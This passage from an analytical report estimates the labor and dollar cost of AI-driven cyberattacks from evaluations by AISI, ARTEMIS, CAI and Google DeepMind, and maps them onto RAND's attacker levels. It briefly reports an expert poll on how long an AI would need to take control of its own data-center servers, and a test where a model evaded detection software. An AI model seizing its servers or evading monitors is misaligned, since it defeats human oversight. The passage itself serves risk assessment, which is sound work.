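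Checking can cost less than the basic formula implies if the model flags its own failures, because a person then checks only the attempts marked successful. If the model marks seven of ten attempts as successful and six of them are, the cost in the example falls from $267 to $237. Some attacks also need almost no checking, because an exploit either opens the target system or doesn't. The Decoder reports AISI's finding that extra computation helps most where agents can verify their own work, for example by testing an exploit. In those cases, a larger token budget raises p while r stays low.

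### What evaluators have paid for tokens

In AISI's experiments with a cap of 50 million tokens, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Irregular instead capped its runs at 1,000 turns, or rounds of interaction. Its runs cost, on average, under $1 for easier challenges, up to $20 for medium and most hard ones, and close to $100 for a few of the hardest.

AISI's cap for an attempt on a range is twice as high. If costs also doubled, an attempt would cost about $20 on average and at most $120. The $100 in the example is cautious at those prices, but the experiments used models released up to November 2025, and a newer model could cost more per token.

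The cap affects the cost per success. If the cap is very low, almost every attempt fails, so the cost per success includes many failed attempts. If it is very high, the attacker keeps paying for runs in which the model made a fatal error long ago or faces a problem it can't solve. AISI and Irregular both found that, on difficult challenges, the cost per success fell as the cap increased, reached a minimum and then rose again.

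Which token cap is cheapest also depends on the cost of checking. The two success rates in the table below come from AISI's illustration of what a larger token budget can do. The table uses a price of 20 cents per million tokens, which matches AISI's average of $10 for a 50-million-token cap, and assumes that every attempt uses its whole budget.

| Token cap | Success rate | Tokens per attempt | Cost per success, tokens only | Cost per success, with $60 of checking per attempt |
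|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | $0.40 | $8 | $1,208 |
| 50 million | 30% | $10 | $33 | $233 |

If tokens are the only expense, many short attempts cost less than a few long ones. If a person must check each result, the long attempts are about five times cheaper, because the attacker pays for far fewer checks. Short attempts also can't replace long ones on every task. Models solved some of AISI's tasks only with more than 10 million tokens, and repeating a 2-million-token attempt might never solve those.

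### When people cost more than tokens

Tokens can be a small part of the running cost. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which AISI staff used several models to look for security flaws in a test copy of AISI's research platform. One model found a five-step attack that let an ordinary user reach other users' data, using less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. AISI doesn't give the staff hours, but one engineer working full time for two weeks at £20 an hour would have cost £1,600, and three teams took part.

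The staff tried three methods: asking a coding agent to review the source code, letting an agent probe the running system by itself, and having a security researcher direct a model and approve each action. Reviewing the source code took the least effort to set up but the most human time overall. It produced the most reports labeled "high" or "critical", and experienced engineers found that many of the flaws were less serious than the model claimed or impossible to exploit. An analyst who priced only the tokens and the setup would have called this the cheapest method.

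Very cheap attempts make the effect stronger. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) reports 44 tests on cyber ranges in which an agent received strategic advice calculated with game theory. The success rate rose from 20.0 to 42.9 percent, and the cost per success fell from 32 cents to 12 cents. One minute of human checking per attempt, at $60 an hour, would raise those costs to about $5.30 and $2.45 and account for most of each. The higher success rate would still be valuable, but mainly because it saves human time.

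Attackers can spend less than defenders on checking reports. A company that receives a hundred reports has to investigate all of them, because any one could describe a serious flaw. A criminal who wants only one way in can start with the most promising report and stop as soon as one works.

### ARTEMIS: AI agents beside ten professionals

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) measured the costs of people and AI agents on a large university's live computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnetworks. A penetration test is an authorized attack that looks for weaknesses. The researchers gave ten professionals a student-level account and a flat $2,000 each, and asked them to work for at least ten hours.

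The AI side consisted of six existing agents and ARTEMIS, which Lin and colleagues built. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model gives tasks to any number of sub-agents, and a separate module checks their findings before submission. They tested two versions of it. One used OpenAI's GPT-5 throughout, and the other used several supervising models with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Each version ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted toward the results.

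Each flaw earned points for its severity and for how hard it was to find and exploit. The mixed-model version came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, with 11 submissions, 82 percent of them valid. The GPT-5 version also made 11 submissions, but only 55 percent were valid, and it beat five of the professionals. Eight of the professionals made between 3 and 13 submissions each, all of them valid, and the other two each had one invalid submission.

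In one false report, ARTEMIS claimed to have logged in with a default password because the server had returned a success code. The server had instead sent it back to the login page, which a person using a browser would have noticed at once. Working through text commands helped elsewhere. Both versions exploited an old server that no professional got into because modern browsers would not load its page.

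Lin and colleagues put the cost of the GPT-5 version at $18.21 an hour and that of the mixed-model version at $59. For the professionals, they used an average US salary of $125,034 a year, or about $60 an hour. The headline comparison of $18 with $60 uses the GPT-5 version, which placed in the middle of the field. The mixed-model version, which placed second, cost almost as much per hour as a professional.

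ARTEMIS ran almost three sub-agents at once on average, so an hour of its work is also not equivalent to an hour of expert labor. Cost per valid finding is a better basis for comparison. The table shows figures calculated from the published results for ten hours, with the professionals at $60 an hour. Its last column adds $60 for an hour of checking each submission, valid or not.

| Tester | Valid submissions | Cost of ten hours | Cost per valid finding | With checking |
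|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | $182 | $30 | $140 |
| ARTEMIS with mixed models | 9 of 11 | $590 | $66 | $139 |
| Average professional | 6.9 of 7.1 | $600 | $87 | $149 |

Excluding the cost of checking reports, the GPT-5 version costs a little over a third as much as a professional. With checking included, all three cost about the same, because checking the GPT-5 version's false reports uses up most of its savings. This result assumes that each check takes an hour. If it took ten minutes, the GPT-5 version would cost about $49 per valid finding and the professional $97.

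These figures count every finding equally, which favors a tester who reports many minor flaws. On the researchers' scale, the GPT-5 version scored 53 and the mixed-model version 95, while the professionals averaged 61.

The hourly costs also omit supervision. For safety, a member of the research team watched the agents at all times, and the university's IT staff monitored the network. Adding one observer at $60 an hour to the GPT-5 version would bring its cost to $78 an hour, more than the professional's. An attacker has less reason to pay for an observer, whose main job was to protect the target.

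Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small for firm statistical conclusions and that the IT staff, who knew about the test, approved actions they would normally have blocked. The study therefore supports comparing the cost of finding flaws in a cooperative network. An intrusion against active defenders could cost either side much more.

### CAI: a 156-fold saving and where it came from

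*CAI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger advantage. CAI is an open-source system for building hacking agents, and most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, the company that developed it. They compared CAI with people on 54 hacking exercises, mostly capture-the-flag problems. CAI was 11 times faster overall. Its model fees were $109, while human labor at €45 ($48.54) an hour cost $17,218, a ratio of 156.

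The results vary widely with difficulty, as the table shows. A speed ratio below 1 means that people were faster.

| Difficulty | CAI's time | Human time | Speed ratio | CAI's cost | Human cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 18 minutes | 237 hours | 799 | $3 | $11,488 | 3,803 |
| Easy | 7.4 hours | 7.2 hours | 0.98 | $43 | $348 | 8 |
| Medium | 8.3 hours | 98 hours | 12 | $41 | $4,765 | 115 |
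| Hard | 10.5 hours | 9.6 hours | 0.91 | $7 | $465 | 68 |
| Insane | 4.8 hours | 3.1 hours | 0.65 | $15 | $150 | 10 |

CAI lost its speed advantage on the hard tasks and was slower than people on the one exercise in the "insane" row. It was still much cheaper, because running the model cost at most a few dollars an hour. The 237 hours for the very easy tasks look odd beside the 9.6 hours for the hard ones.

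This is explained by how the researchers obtained the human times. They write that they measured people with the same setup and tools and took the best performer on each exercise. But for exercises from the training platform Hack The Box, they list "First Blood" times, which are the times of the first person or team to solve a problem, and the totals include these times. For instance, the human time in the "insane" row is exactly the First Blood time for one machine, Infiltrator.

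First Blood times probably include long periods when nobody was working on the problem. The record for SpookyPass, a very easy reverse-engineering task that CAI solved in 19 seconds, is 417,540 seconds, or almost five days. Two very easy forensics tasks have records of more than two days each, while the record for another is ten seconds. At $48.54 an hour, SpookyPass alone adds about $5,630 to the human cost, and the three long records make up 64 percent of the total human time.

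The robotics exercises have a similar problem. Their human time is exactly 84 hours, which looks more like an estimate than a measurement. Nearly all of those hours must belong to the medium row, because the Hack The Box records already account for almost all of the very easy row and the other rows are too small to contain them.

Without the three long records and the robotics exercises, human time falls from 355 hours to 44. CAI's speed advantage drops from 11 times to about 1.4, and its cost advantage from 156 times to about 21. The remaining saving is large, but most of the published saving came from a few doubtful times. Records from problems that attracted little competition made the expert-hour labels too long here, whereas contest records made them too short in the earlier hacking horizons.

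Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues consider Hack The Box's full machines a more realistic comparison than its single problems, because people compete much harder on them. CAI beat the First Blood time on one of 11 machines and took 27 hours for the whole set, compared with 16 hours for the fastest people. A typical professional would be slower than the record holders, so this comparison probably understates the labor that CAI could replace.

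CAI's costs are also incomplete. The researchers chose the best combination of model and agent design for each exercise, while an attacker facing a new target would also have to pay for some combinations that don't work. The figures count only model fees, although people helped with some exercises. Paying someone $48.54 an hour to watch the whole Infiltrator run would add $232 to the $15 in fees, for a total above the $150 for a human. But one researcher monitored several runs at once, which would divide the cost of monitoring among them.

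The company's 2026 paper repeats the original times and costs, including the 156-fold saving, so it doesn't provide independent confirmation.

### Which wage?

In Lin and colleagues' study, the professionals' average salary is about $60 an hour, but they were paid a flat $2,000 for ten hours of work, or $200 an hour. The higher rate may be closer to what a short engagement costs, since it had to be high enough to persuade professionals to take on extra work. RAND's budget for OC3 allows $104 to $208 per hour of labor, also well above the salary.

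Attackers may pay much less than either. A criminal group or state contractor in a low-wage country might pay an illustrative $2,000 for a 160-hour month, or $12.50 an hour. The table below prices the 20-hour task at four rates. The running cost uses the earlier assumptions of $100 per attempt and a 60 percent success rate, with one hour of checking at the same wage.

| Hourly rate | Where the rate comes from | Replacement value | Running cost | Value divided by cost |
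|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | Illustrative salary of $2,000 a month | $250 | $188 | 1.3 |
| $48.54 | Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' human rate | $971 | $248 | 3.9 |
| $60 | Average US penetration tester's salary | $1,200 | $267 | 4.5 |
| $200 | Lin and colleagues' payment, for ten hours | $4,000 | $500 | 8.0 |

The replacement value changes by a factor of 16 although the model did the same work. The attacker paying the lowest wages saves only $62, and at wages below about $9 an hour, hiring the expert would be cheaper. AI therefore saves the most money for attackers who pay their staff the most. A poorly paid group may still want the model for its speed or for skills its members lack.

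The right hourly rate depends on the question. A company deciding whether to replace a hired penetration test should use the consultancy's price, which covers the firm's sales, insurance, idle time and profit as well as the tester's pay. An estimate of what a criminal group would save should use what the group pays its hackers, including any share of the proceeds. An estimate for a government agency should add the cost of pensions, training and security clearances to the salary.

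An analyst comparing models should apply the same fixed wage to all of them. The dollar figures then add no information beyond the hours, because every model's hours are multiplied by the same number. Dollars are useful for comparing AI work with other things an attacker could buy.

These wages apply only if the attacker can find someone to hire. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that a shortage of skilled people has long forced attackers to choose between targeting a few valuable victims and running crude automated attacks on many. If a group can't recruit an expert at any salary, AI gives it a capability it lacked, and multiplying hours by a wage understates what that capability is worth to the group.

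### Why an exploit's price is not its labor cost

Buyers pay for working exploits, and software companies pay rewards, known as bug bounties, to people who report flaws. These prices mostly reflect what the result is worth to the buyer and only loosely how long someone worked on it, so they are a weak measure of labor even though they are already in dollars.

Lin and colleagues note that bounty programs pay disproportionately more for critical flaws. If two researchers each spent 50 hours and one found a critical flaw while the other found a minor one, their labor would cost the same, but their rewards could differ many times over. The reward may be zero if someone else has already reported the flaw. When people without a security background spent a week looking for bugs with CAI, the bounty platform HackerOne marked two of their six findings as duplicates.

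A seller also has to recover the cost of searches that found nothing. Suppose a search takes 200 hours at $60 an hour, and one in five produces a usable exploit. Each search costs $12,000 in labor, so the seller has to earn at least $60,000 per exploit to break even. The buyer may pay still more for secrecy or exclusive use. Dividing a $60,000 price by $60 an hour gives 1,000 hours, which is the labor for all five searches and five times the 200 hours spent on the successful one.

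The labor cost per target also depends on how many systems an exploit works on. Zhuo and colleagues point out that much of the cost of developing an exploit is the same however many people use the vulnerable software. The same $12,000 of labor comes to $12 per target if the exploit works on 1,000 systems, and $12,000 if it works on one. Attackers have therefore concentrated on widely used software. If AI cuts the labor cost to $500, attacking a single rare system can become profitable, even though the market price of an exploit for popular software may hardly change.

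An attack that very rarely succeeds can also be profitable if each attempt is cheap. An attacker who tries 1,000 systems at $1 each and breaks into one has spent $1,000 on that success. If the victim yields $5,000, the attacker makes a $4,000 profit but may have saved only a few hours of expert work. Profit, exploit price and replacement value are separate quantities, and only replacement value is an estimate of labor.

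### Why dollar figures age quickly

Wages change slowly, but the cost of running a model depends on token prices and on how many tokens people use. Zhuo and colleagues expect that cost to keep declining, but budgets per attempt are growing. AISI expects that performance on its ranges would keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, which gives an attacker a reason to spend more.

Falling token prices and growing token budgets can offset each other. If the price per token halves while the attacker raises the budget from 2 million to 50 million tokens, each attempt costs 12.5 times as much. The success rate may rise too, so the cost per success could rise or fall. Willison (2026), a blogger, quotes Drew Breunig's conclusion from AISI's tests of Mythos Preview that security is becoming a contest of spending, in which defenders would have to spend more tokens finding flaws than attackers spend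 exploiting them. If that is right, budgets will follow the value of the target and need not fall with token prices.

Models also cost more to run on longer tasks, which need far more tokens. At the low end of AISI's data, a one-hour task uses a million tokens and a one-week task uses a billion. At 20 cents per million tokens, those tasks cost 20 cents and $200. An expert at $60 an hour would cost $60 for the one-hour task, 300 times as much as the model, and $2,400 for a 40-hour week, 12 times as much.

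These token counts are low estimates for a real attacker. For each task, AISI plotted the fewest tokens any observed agent had needed to solve it, so failed attempts and less efficient models would raise the cost. The calculation still shows why a saving measured on short exercises can't simply be scaled up to a long operation.

An evaluator can keep a dollar estimate useful for longer by also publishing the model, the tokens used per attempt, the success rate and the hours of human checking. In the example of the 20-hour task, if the cost of an attempt fell from $100 to $20, the running cost would fall from $267 to $133. The hour of human checking, which cheaper tokens don't reduce, would then make up three quarters of the running cost.

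## Which attacker level does a converted figure point to?

An analyst could argue that one test result points to RAND's OC1, OC2 or OC3, depending on which converted figure they compare with the scale. For example, the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview finished AISI's corporate range, which takes an expert about 20 hours, in six of ten attempts. At the earlier illustrative prices of $100 per attempt and $60 for an hour of human checking, one success costs $267.

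### One intrusion, three levels

Each of RAND's definitions sets an upper limit, so a converted figure belongs to the lowest level whose limit it doesn't exceed. If RAND's durations are interpreted as long as possible, the labor limits are 40 hours for OC1, 240 for OC2, 9,600 for OC3, 192,000 for OC4 and 9.6 million for OC5.

By length, the intrusion falls within OC1, because 20 hours is less than the three to five working days of a lone amateur. The running cost of one success also fits OC1's budget of $1,000. An analyst who looks at volume would instead count the 480 successes needed to match the 9,600 hours that ten professionals work in six months. At a 60 percent success rate, 480 successes take 800 attempts, which cost $80,000, or $128,000 with checking. The same number of expert hours would cost $576,000 at $60 an hour.

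| Reading | Figure | Lowest level that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the task | 20 hours | OC1 |
| Running cost of one success | $167, or $267 with checking | OC1 |
| Replacement value of one success | $1,200 | OC2 |
| Labor in 480 successes | 9,600 hours | OC3 |
| Running cost of 480 successes | $80,000, or $128,000 with checking | OC3 |
| Replacement value of 480 successes | $576,000 | OC3 |

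Small changes in the assumptions move some of these rows to a different attacker level. The replacement value of one success is only $200 above OC1's budget, and at the CAI study's rate of $48.54 an hour it would be $971, which is within that budget. If an attacker spends $2,400 on setup and succeeds only once, the running cost is $2,667, which puts the same intrusion in OC2.

The rows for 480 successes are more stable. At success rates from 26 to 88 percent, the attacker needs about 545 to 1,850 attempts and pays roughly $87,000 to $295,000, including checking. These sums all fall in OC3, but mainly because that level covers every budget from $10,000 to $1 million. With fewer repeats, labor and running cost can point to different levels. Thirteen successes amount to 260 hours, which exceeds OC2's limit, but cost only $3,467, which is well within OC2's budget.

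A bigger weakness of the volume reading is that the analyst chooses the number of repeats. The number 480 comes from the top of OC3, and nothing in the test supports it over any other number. With an equally capable model, the total would match OC4 at 9,600 successes and the top of OC5 at 480,000, which would cost $128 million to run.

### What each budget buys

The readings also differ because RAND's definitions pair an amount of labor with a budget, and the pairs make sense only at something like human wages. The budgets work out to between $25 and $260 per hour of labor, but the model in the example does an hour's worth of expert work for about $13. The table shows how much work each budget would buy at that price.

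| Level | Budget | Labor in the definition | Expert hours the budget buys from the model | Level with that much labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | $1,000 | 24 to 40 hours | 75 | OC2 |
| OC2 | $10,000 | 120 to 240 hours | 750 | OC3 |
| OC3 | $1 million | 4,800 to 9,600 hours | 75,000 | OC4 |
| OC4 | $10 million | 192,000 hours | 750,000 | OC5 |
| OC5 | $1 billion | 3.84 to 9.6 million hours | 75 million | Above the scale |

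Each attacker level's budget buys more labor than the level includes. OC2's $10,000 buys 750 hours of work, about three times what one professional could do in six weeks. A planner who matches a converted figure to a level by budget will therefore choose a lower level than one who matches it by hours.

The shift is less certain at the bottom of the scale. If the true success rate is 26 percent, the model costs about $31 per expert hour and OC1's budget buys 33 hours, which is no more than the amateur could work in person. The levels in the other four rows do not change at that price.

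The table doesn't show that AI moves every attacker up a level, because RAND's definitions also include skill, duration, infrastructure and access, none of which the extra hours provide. The hours in the table are also all spent on one kind of intrusion.

### Size and difficulty

Hours measure the size of an operation, not its difficulty. An attacker who repeats the 20-hour intrusion at 480 companies with the same weaknesses does far more damage than in a single intrusion, but never beats a stronger defense than the first company's. If the attacker repeats it on the same network instead, the last 479 intrusions gain almost nothing.

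On a time-horizon curve with a slope of 0.6, a model with a 60 percent chance of completing a 20-hour task has about a 0.7 percent chance of completing a single 9,600-hour task. This is only an illustration, because 9,600 hours is 800 times the length of the longest task in AISI's narrow suite. But it shows that the model could reach OC3's total by completing many shorter tasks while failing almost every 9,600-hour task.

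Repeated runs may also involve less work than their labels indicate. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by using progress that another model had already made on the target. An analyst who credits both runs with the full expert time would count some of the work twice.

Making many attempts can still help an attacker get past a defense that works most of the time. If each of 800 attempts has an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, about eight will succeed. But if the attempts all depend on the same weakness and the defender has closed it, they aren't independent and all 800 will fail.

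RAND's expert ratings of attack methods account for difficulty. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who identified 44 methods for stealing algorithmic insights, stress that a real campaign usually combines several. The experts rated some methods as feasible even for OC1, including the use of exposed passwords and badly configured systems, because they depend on the defender's mistakes. They rated tampering with hardware before it reaches the target as much harder for OC1 and OC2 attackers, because it takes physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a sustained presence. Thousands of hours spent on exposed passwords would not provide any of these. The methods a model carried out can therefore be a better guide to its place on the scale than the number of hours an expert would have needed.

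### Why hours don't add up to skill

No number of ordinary expert hours equals OC5's expertise, which is years ahead of the public state of the art. If ten thousand competent professionals all lack a technique, they will still lack it after a year of running standard intrusions.

An attacker might gain advanced expertise through labor, but only if that labor is successful research. Intelligence agencies presumably got ahead through years of such research, and an attacker with millions of hours of it from AI might catch up. Completing a known 20-hour attack 480,000 times would match the top of OC5's labor, but it wouldn't show that an AI model can discover anything.

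The conversion is also least informative about OC5, the level that worries planners most, because tests with expert-hour labels are poorly suited to detecting that level of skill. To label a task, an evaluator needs an expert who can solve it or at least estimate how long it would take, so the task usually lies within what experts already know. A model that found an entirely new class of attack might demonstrate the skill in OC5's definition, but evaluators would have no human time to convert.

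Even below OC5, hours can rank work in the wrong order. Suppose a specialist with rare skills needs eight hours to find a flaw that gives access to every copy of a widely used program, while a generalist spends a 160-hour month on routine intrusions. The generalist's work counts for 20 times as many hours, although an attacker might well prefer the flaw. Converting hours to dollars may not correct the order. If the generalist earns $60 an hour, the month costs $9,600, and the specialist would have to earn $1,200 an hour for the eight hours to cost as much.

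The skill problem also appears at the low end of the scale. In an earlier RAND study, novices and technically skilled users had eight hours and chatbots built on the leading models of August 2025, but they almost never solved the harder hacking challenges. When Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it solved each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Both the hours and the dollars understate what a novice would gain from the agent, because it supplies skill that eight hours of a novice's time did not replace.

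### The case for converting anyway

Labor is a unit that both evaluators and planners understand. A planner can compare 20 hours of expert work for about $267 with an attacker's staff and budget, which isn't possible with a 60 percent success rate on "The Last Ones."

Converted figures also show the direction of change, since an error that affects every label by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged. AISI calculated from METR's results that the 80% horizon for software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to its own February estimate of 4.7 months for hacking tasks. The two suites measure different kinds of work, so their agreement makes it more likely that the growth is real, even if the hours are uncertain in both.

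To forecast when a model will reach an attacker level, an analyst must first decide what counts as reaching it. A horizon of one month of expert work, or 160 hours, is one possible threshold for OC3, but it is within OC2's labor. A horizon equal to OC3's full 9,600 hours is almost six doublings longer, which adds about 28 months to the forecast at 4.7 months per doubling. By comparison, doubling every expert-hour label would move the date by less than five months.

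A conversion is best used to set a lower bound on one dimension, such as expert labor. Even if the success rate is only 26 percent, $10,000 buys about 325 expert hours of the simulated intrusion, more than the 240 hours that OC2's lone professional could provide. Planners should therefore not assume that an OC2 attacker will run out of labor after 240 hours in attacks of this type. The bound applies only to undefended networks like the range, because active defenses could lower the success rate enough to remove the advantage.

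### Rules for a defensible conversion

An analyst should first say whether "equivalent to OC3" refers to labor, running cost or replacement value. For a volume figure, the analyst should also justify the number of repeats. Counting 30 intrusions is reasonable if an attacker wants to rob 30 companies with similar networks, but multiplying by 480 because it produces an OC3 total is not.

The statement should also give the reliability, the token budget and the type of task, as AISI does for Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon. The token budget matters especially on ranges, where AISI found that performance rose steadily with the logarithm of the computation used, with no plateau. If the statement omits the budget, a model could appear to move up a level just because someone paid for more tokens.

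Dollar figures should state the wage they assume, and every figure should have a lower and upper bound. For the corporate range, a statement that follows these rules would specify an undefended simulated network, a starting foothold and up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Under those conditions, the model completes an attack that takes an expert 14 to 20 hours in 26 to 88 percent of attempts. At $100 per attempt and $60 an hour for both checking and expert labor, a success costs $182 to $615 and has a replacement value of $840 to $1,200. The attack's length and running cost place it at OC1. Its replacement value could place it at OC1 or OC2, because AISI's two estimates of the expert time fall on either side of the boundary.

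The analyst should also choose the reading before seeing the results. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a paper on testing open-weight models, recommends that evaluators state explicitly how the attacker they assume maps to their test design, and register this in advance. Otherwise, people could report whichever reading suits them, such as length for a developer that wants to release the model or volume for a critic.

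Matching a test to the attacker's budget, as the paper suggests, is also a simpler way to use the OC levels. An evaluator can fix the budget at an OC1 attacker's $1,000 and estimate that attacker's chance of success. At $160 per attempt, including checking, the budget pays for six attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 99.6 percent at a 60 percent success rate and 84 percent at a 26 percent rate. This calculation doesn't require an expert wage or a claim that the model is "at" any level.

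The same paper suggests giving the model hints about what the attacker would already know. An experienced OC3 group would not get stuck on a step that any professional can do, so a model that fails at that step may still be useful to the group. The paper also warns that tests with a single session or a single actor may underestimate what an organization could accomplish. Mappings to OC3 and above may therefore be too low even when evaluators follow every rule.

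### Published mappings

Published conversions that go all the way from a test score to an OC level are hard to find. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) comes close by converting scores on the contest problems in CyBench into the size of a hacking team. The forecast supports AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress.

Dean starts with a "hacking horizon", the time a top five-person team would need for tasks the AI completes in half of its attempts. A model that solves every CyBench problem, including one that took the fastest team 25 hours, gets a horizon of five hours. Dean divides the 25 hours by five because contest problems always have a solution, while a team attacking a real system might have to try about five approaches before one works. Once CyBench becomes too easy to measure progress, the forecast extends the horizon using Dean's projections of how much AI will speed up AI research.

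Multiplying the horizon by five gives hours of labor, and dividing that labor by a deadline gives a number of hackers. For August 2027, Dean projects a horizon of 400 hours, which converts to 2,000 hours of labor. That is 250 hackers working for an eight-hour day or ten working for 200 hours, a period Dean calls a week in one place and a month in another. Dean assumes that the advantages and disadvantages of larger teams roughly cancel out.

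The forecast includes RAND's five levels but doesn't assign one to these teams. The 250-person team doesn't fit any single level. Its 2,000 hours of labor fall in OC3, but it has more people than the 100 in OC4, and its single day of work is shorter than OC1's several days. The ten-person team fits OC3 much better, with the same staff size and a somewhat shorter duration. Both teams work the same number of hours, so hours alone can't determine the level.

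Judged by the rules above, Dean's conversion is strongest on cost. It counts a task as solved only if the AI's computing costs no more than paying people to do the same work. This limit grows with the task, unlike a fixed token cap, but its size depends on an hourly wage that Dean does not set. The AI may submit up to ten answers per problem and learn whether each is correct, which a real attacker can do only with some targets.

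Reliability is a more serious problem. The hacking horizon uses a 50% success rate, but Dean defines the equivalent team as one whose tasks the AI can complete 95% of the time. The conversion doesn't adjust for this difference. On a curve with a slope of 0.6, the 95% horizon is about a thirtieth of the 50% horizon, so 400 hours would shrink to about 13. The AI would then be equivalent to about eight hackers for a day instead of 250. With a slope of 1, it would be equivalent to about 32 hackers. Dean acknowledges high uncertainty in many of the predictions but gives no ranges for the team sizes.

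Dean also reports a poll that links hours more directly to RAND's scale. Ten participants in an AI security session estimated the horizon an AI would need to take control of its own servers in a data center with level 4 security, which is meant to stop OC4 operations. Their estimate was about 271 days, which Dean treats as roughly a year, or 3,000 hours. For a five-person team, this is 15,000 hours of labor, more than OC3's limit of 9,600 and far below the 192,000 hours in OC4's definition. The estimate is consistent with OC4, but it comes from very few people and concerns an AI that already runs inside the data center, while an outside attacker would first have to get in.

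*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses the levels differently, to describe who is attacking. It models nine attack scenarios, some with an attacker level in the name, such as "OC3 Ransomware", and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. CyBench scores and results from BountyBench, another set of hacking tasks, serve as evidence for these estimates. The models don't need to convert a score into hours or assign an OC level to the AI.

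This design separates size from difficulty. In the models, repeating one intrusion 480 times increases the number of attacks, while becoming able to break into better-defended companies changes the targets. Murray and colleagues also give ranges, which they obtained by asking experts for confidence intervals and combining the answers in simulations. Nine experts estimated the effects of AI for one scenario in two rounds, with a discussion in between. For the other scenarios, the estimates came from language models playing the role of experts.

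The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than about probabilities of success. Their estimates also diverged more as the benchmark tasks got harder. A volume reading depends on a quantity of this kind, the number of attacks someone will carry out, so any single figure for it deserves little confidence. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet.

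Their comparisons between scenarios are still informative. In seven of the nine, AI as capable as the leading systems of the time increased the estimated harm. In the models, it did not consistently help weaker attackers more than stronger ones, or the reverse, which is another reason to doubt that cheaper labor moves every attacker up one level.

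## Does converting each phase of an attack separately work better?

A single total of hours or dollars doesn't show which parts of an attack AI makes faster or cheaper. An analyst can find out by dividing the attack into phases, estimating the hours or dollars each phase takes when people do all the work, and then estimating how much AI reduces each figure.

Suppose an attack has four phases that cost 10, 60, 20 and 10 units, or 100 in total (all invented figures). If AI makes the 60-unit phase ten times cheaper, the whole attack costs 46 units. The same tenfold saving on the first phase leaves a total of 91. In general, if a phase makes up a share s of the original cost and AI makes it k times cheaper, then:

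new cost / old cost = 1 − s + s/k

Computer scientists use the same relation, called Amdahl's law, to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. The table applies it to the two phases.

| AI makes the phase | Total cost if AI helps with the 60-unit phase | Total cost if AI helps with the first 10-unit phase |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times cheaper | 70 | 95 |
| 10 times cheaper | 46 | 91 |
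| 100 times cheaper | 40.6 | 90.1 |
| Free | 40 | 90 |

Once AI cuts the cost of the 60-unit phase to 6 units, even a perfect model can save only another 6 on that phase. The 20-unit phase is now the most expensive, so progress on it would matter more. The new cost of a phase should also include all the costs of running it. If human checking of the AI's work on the 60-unit phase adds 10 units, the attack costs 56 units instead of 46.

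### How Google DeepMind looked for costly phases

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) built a set of tests for Google DeepMind around this idea in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They argue that the main risk from advanced AI in hacking is a sharp fall in the cost of phases that used to be too slow, expensive or difficult for most attackers.

They divide attacks into seven phases, following a model from the defense company Lockheed Martin. The attacker researches the target (reconnaissance), prepares malicious software (weaponization), gets it to the target (delivery) and uses a weakness to run it (exploitation). The attacker then sets up lasting access (installation), controls the infected machines remotely (command and control), and steals, encrypts or destroys data (actions on objectives).

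Economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of typical goods, and Rodriguez and colleagues propose tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks. To fill it, they used Google's records of more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with incident databases, security companies' reports and expert advice. They chose attacks that are common, do serious damage and seem likely to benefit from AI. The paper mentions seven types but lists six:

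- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a service with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communication between two parties
- SQL injection, which slips commands into a website's database
- zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about

Google's records can only include attempts that it detected, so the basket may underrepresent attackers who hide their use of AI well.

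Next, Rodriguez and colleagues looked for bottlenecks, the phases that are hardest for an attacker. In a zero-day attack, for example, the attacker has to find an unknown flaw, which can take specialists months, and then use it before anyone fixes it. The researchers judged difficulty by the time, human effort, and knowledge required, and by how hard it is to repeat the attack on many targets. A total in expert hours covers only time and effort.

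The framework's final step combines the savings across the basket into one "cost differential score", possibly giving more weight to common or critical attacks. But the published results are success rates and a chart of the phases where costs might fall. The paper gives no cost in hours or dollars for any phase, so it doesn't carry out the conversion it describes.

### From 12 of 50 to 11 of 12

Outside organizations helped build 50 new challenges for the framework. In some, the model must exploit a flaw in a single service. In others, it must complete a task without triggering detection software, or reach a goal across a simulated network. Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 12 of the 50 challenges but none of the 12 hard ones.

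The model solved 40 percent of the challenges on staying hidden, 30 percent of those on malware development, 11 percent of those on gathering information and 6 percent of those on exploiting flaws. These differences partly reflect how the testers built the challenges, so they don't establish that AI would save attackers the most on staying hidden. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the challenges on staying hidden usually required shorter sequences of exact commands, and the model often made small errors in long ones.

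The result for a phase also depends on what the attacker knows about the defenses. Gemini 2.0 Flash searched a large file system undetected in 50 percent of attempts when it could see how the detector worked, and in 5 percent when it could not.

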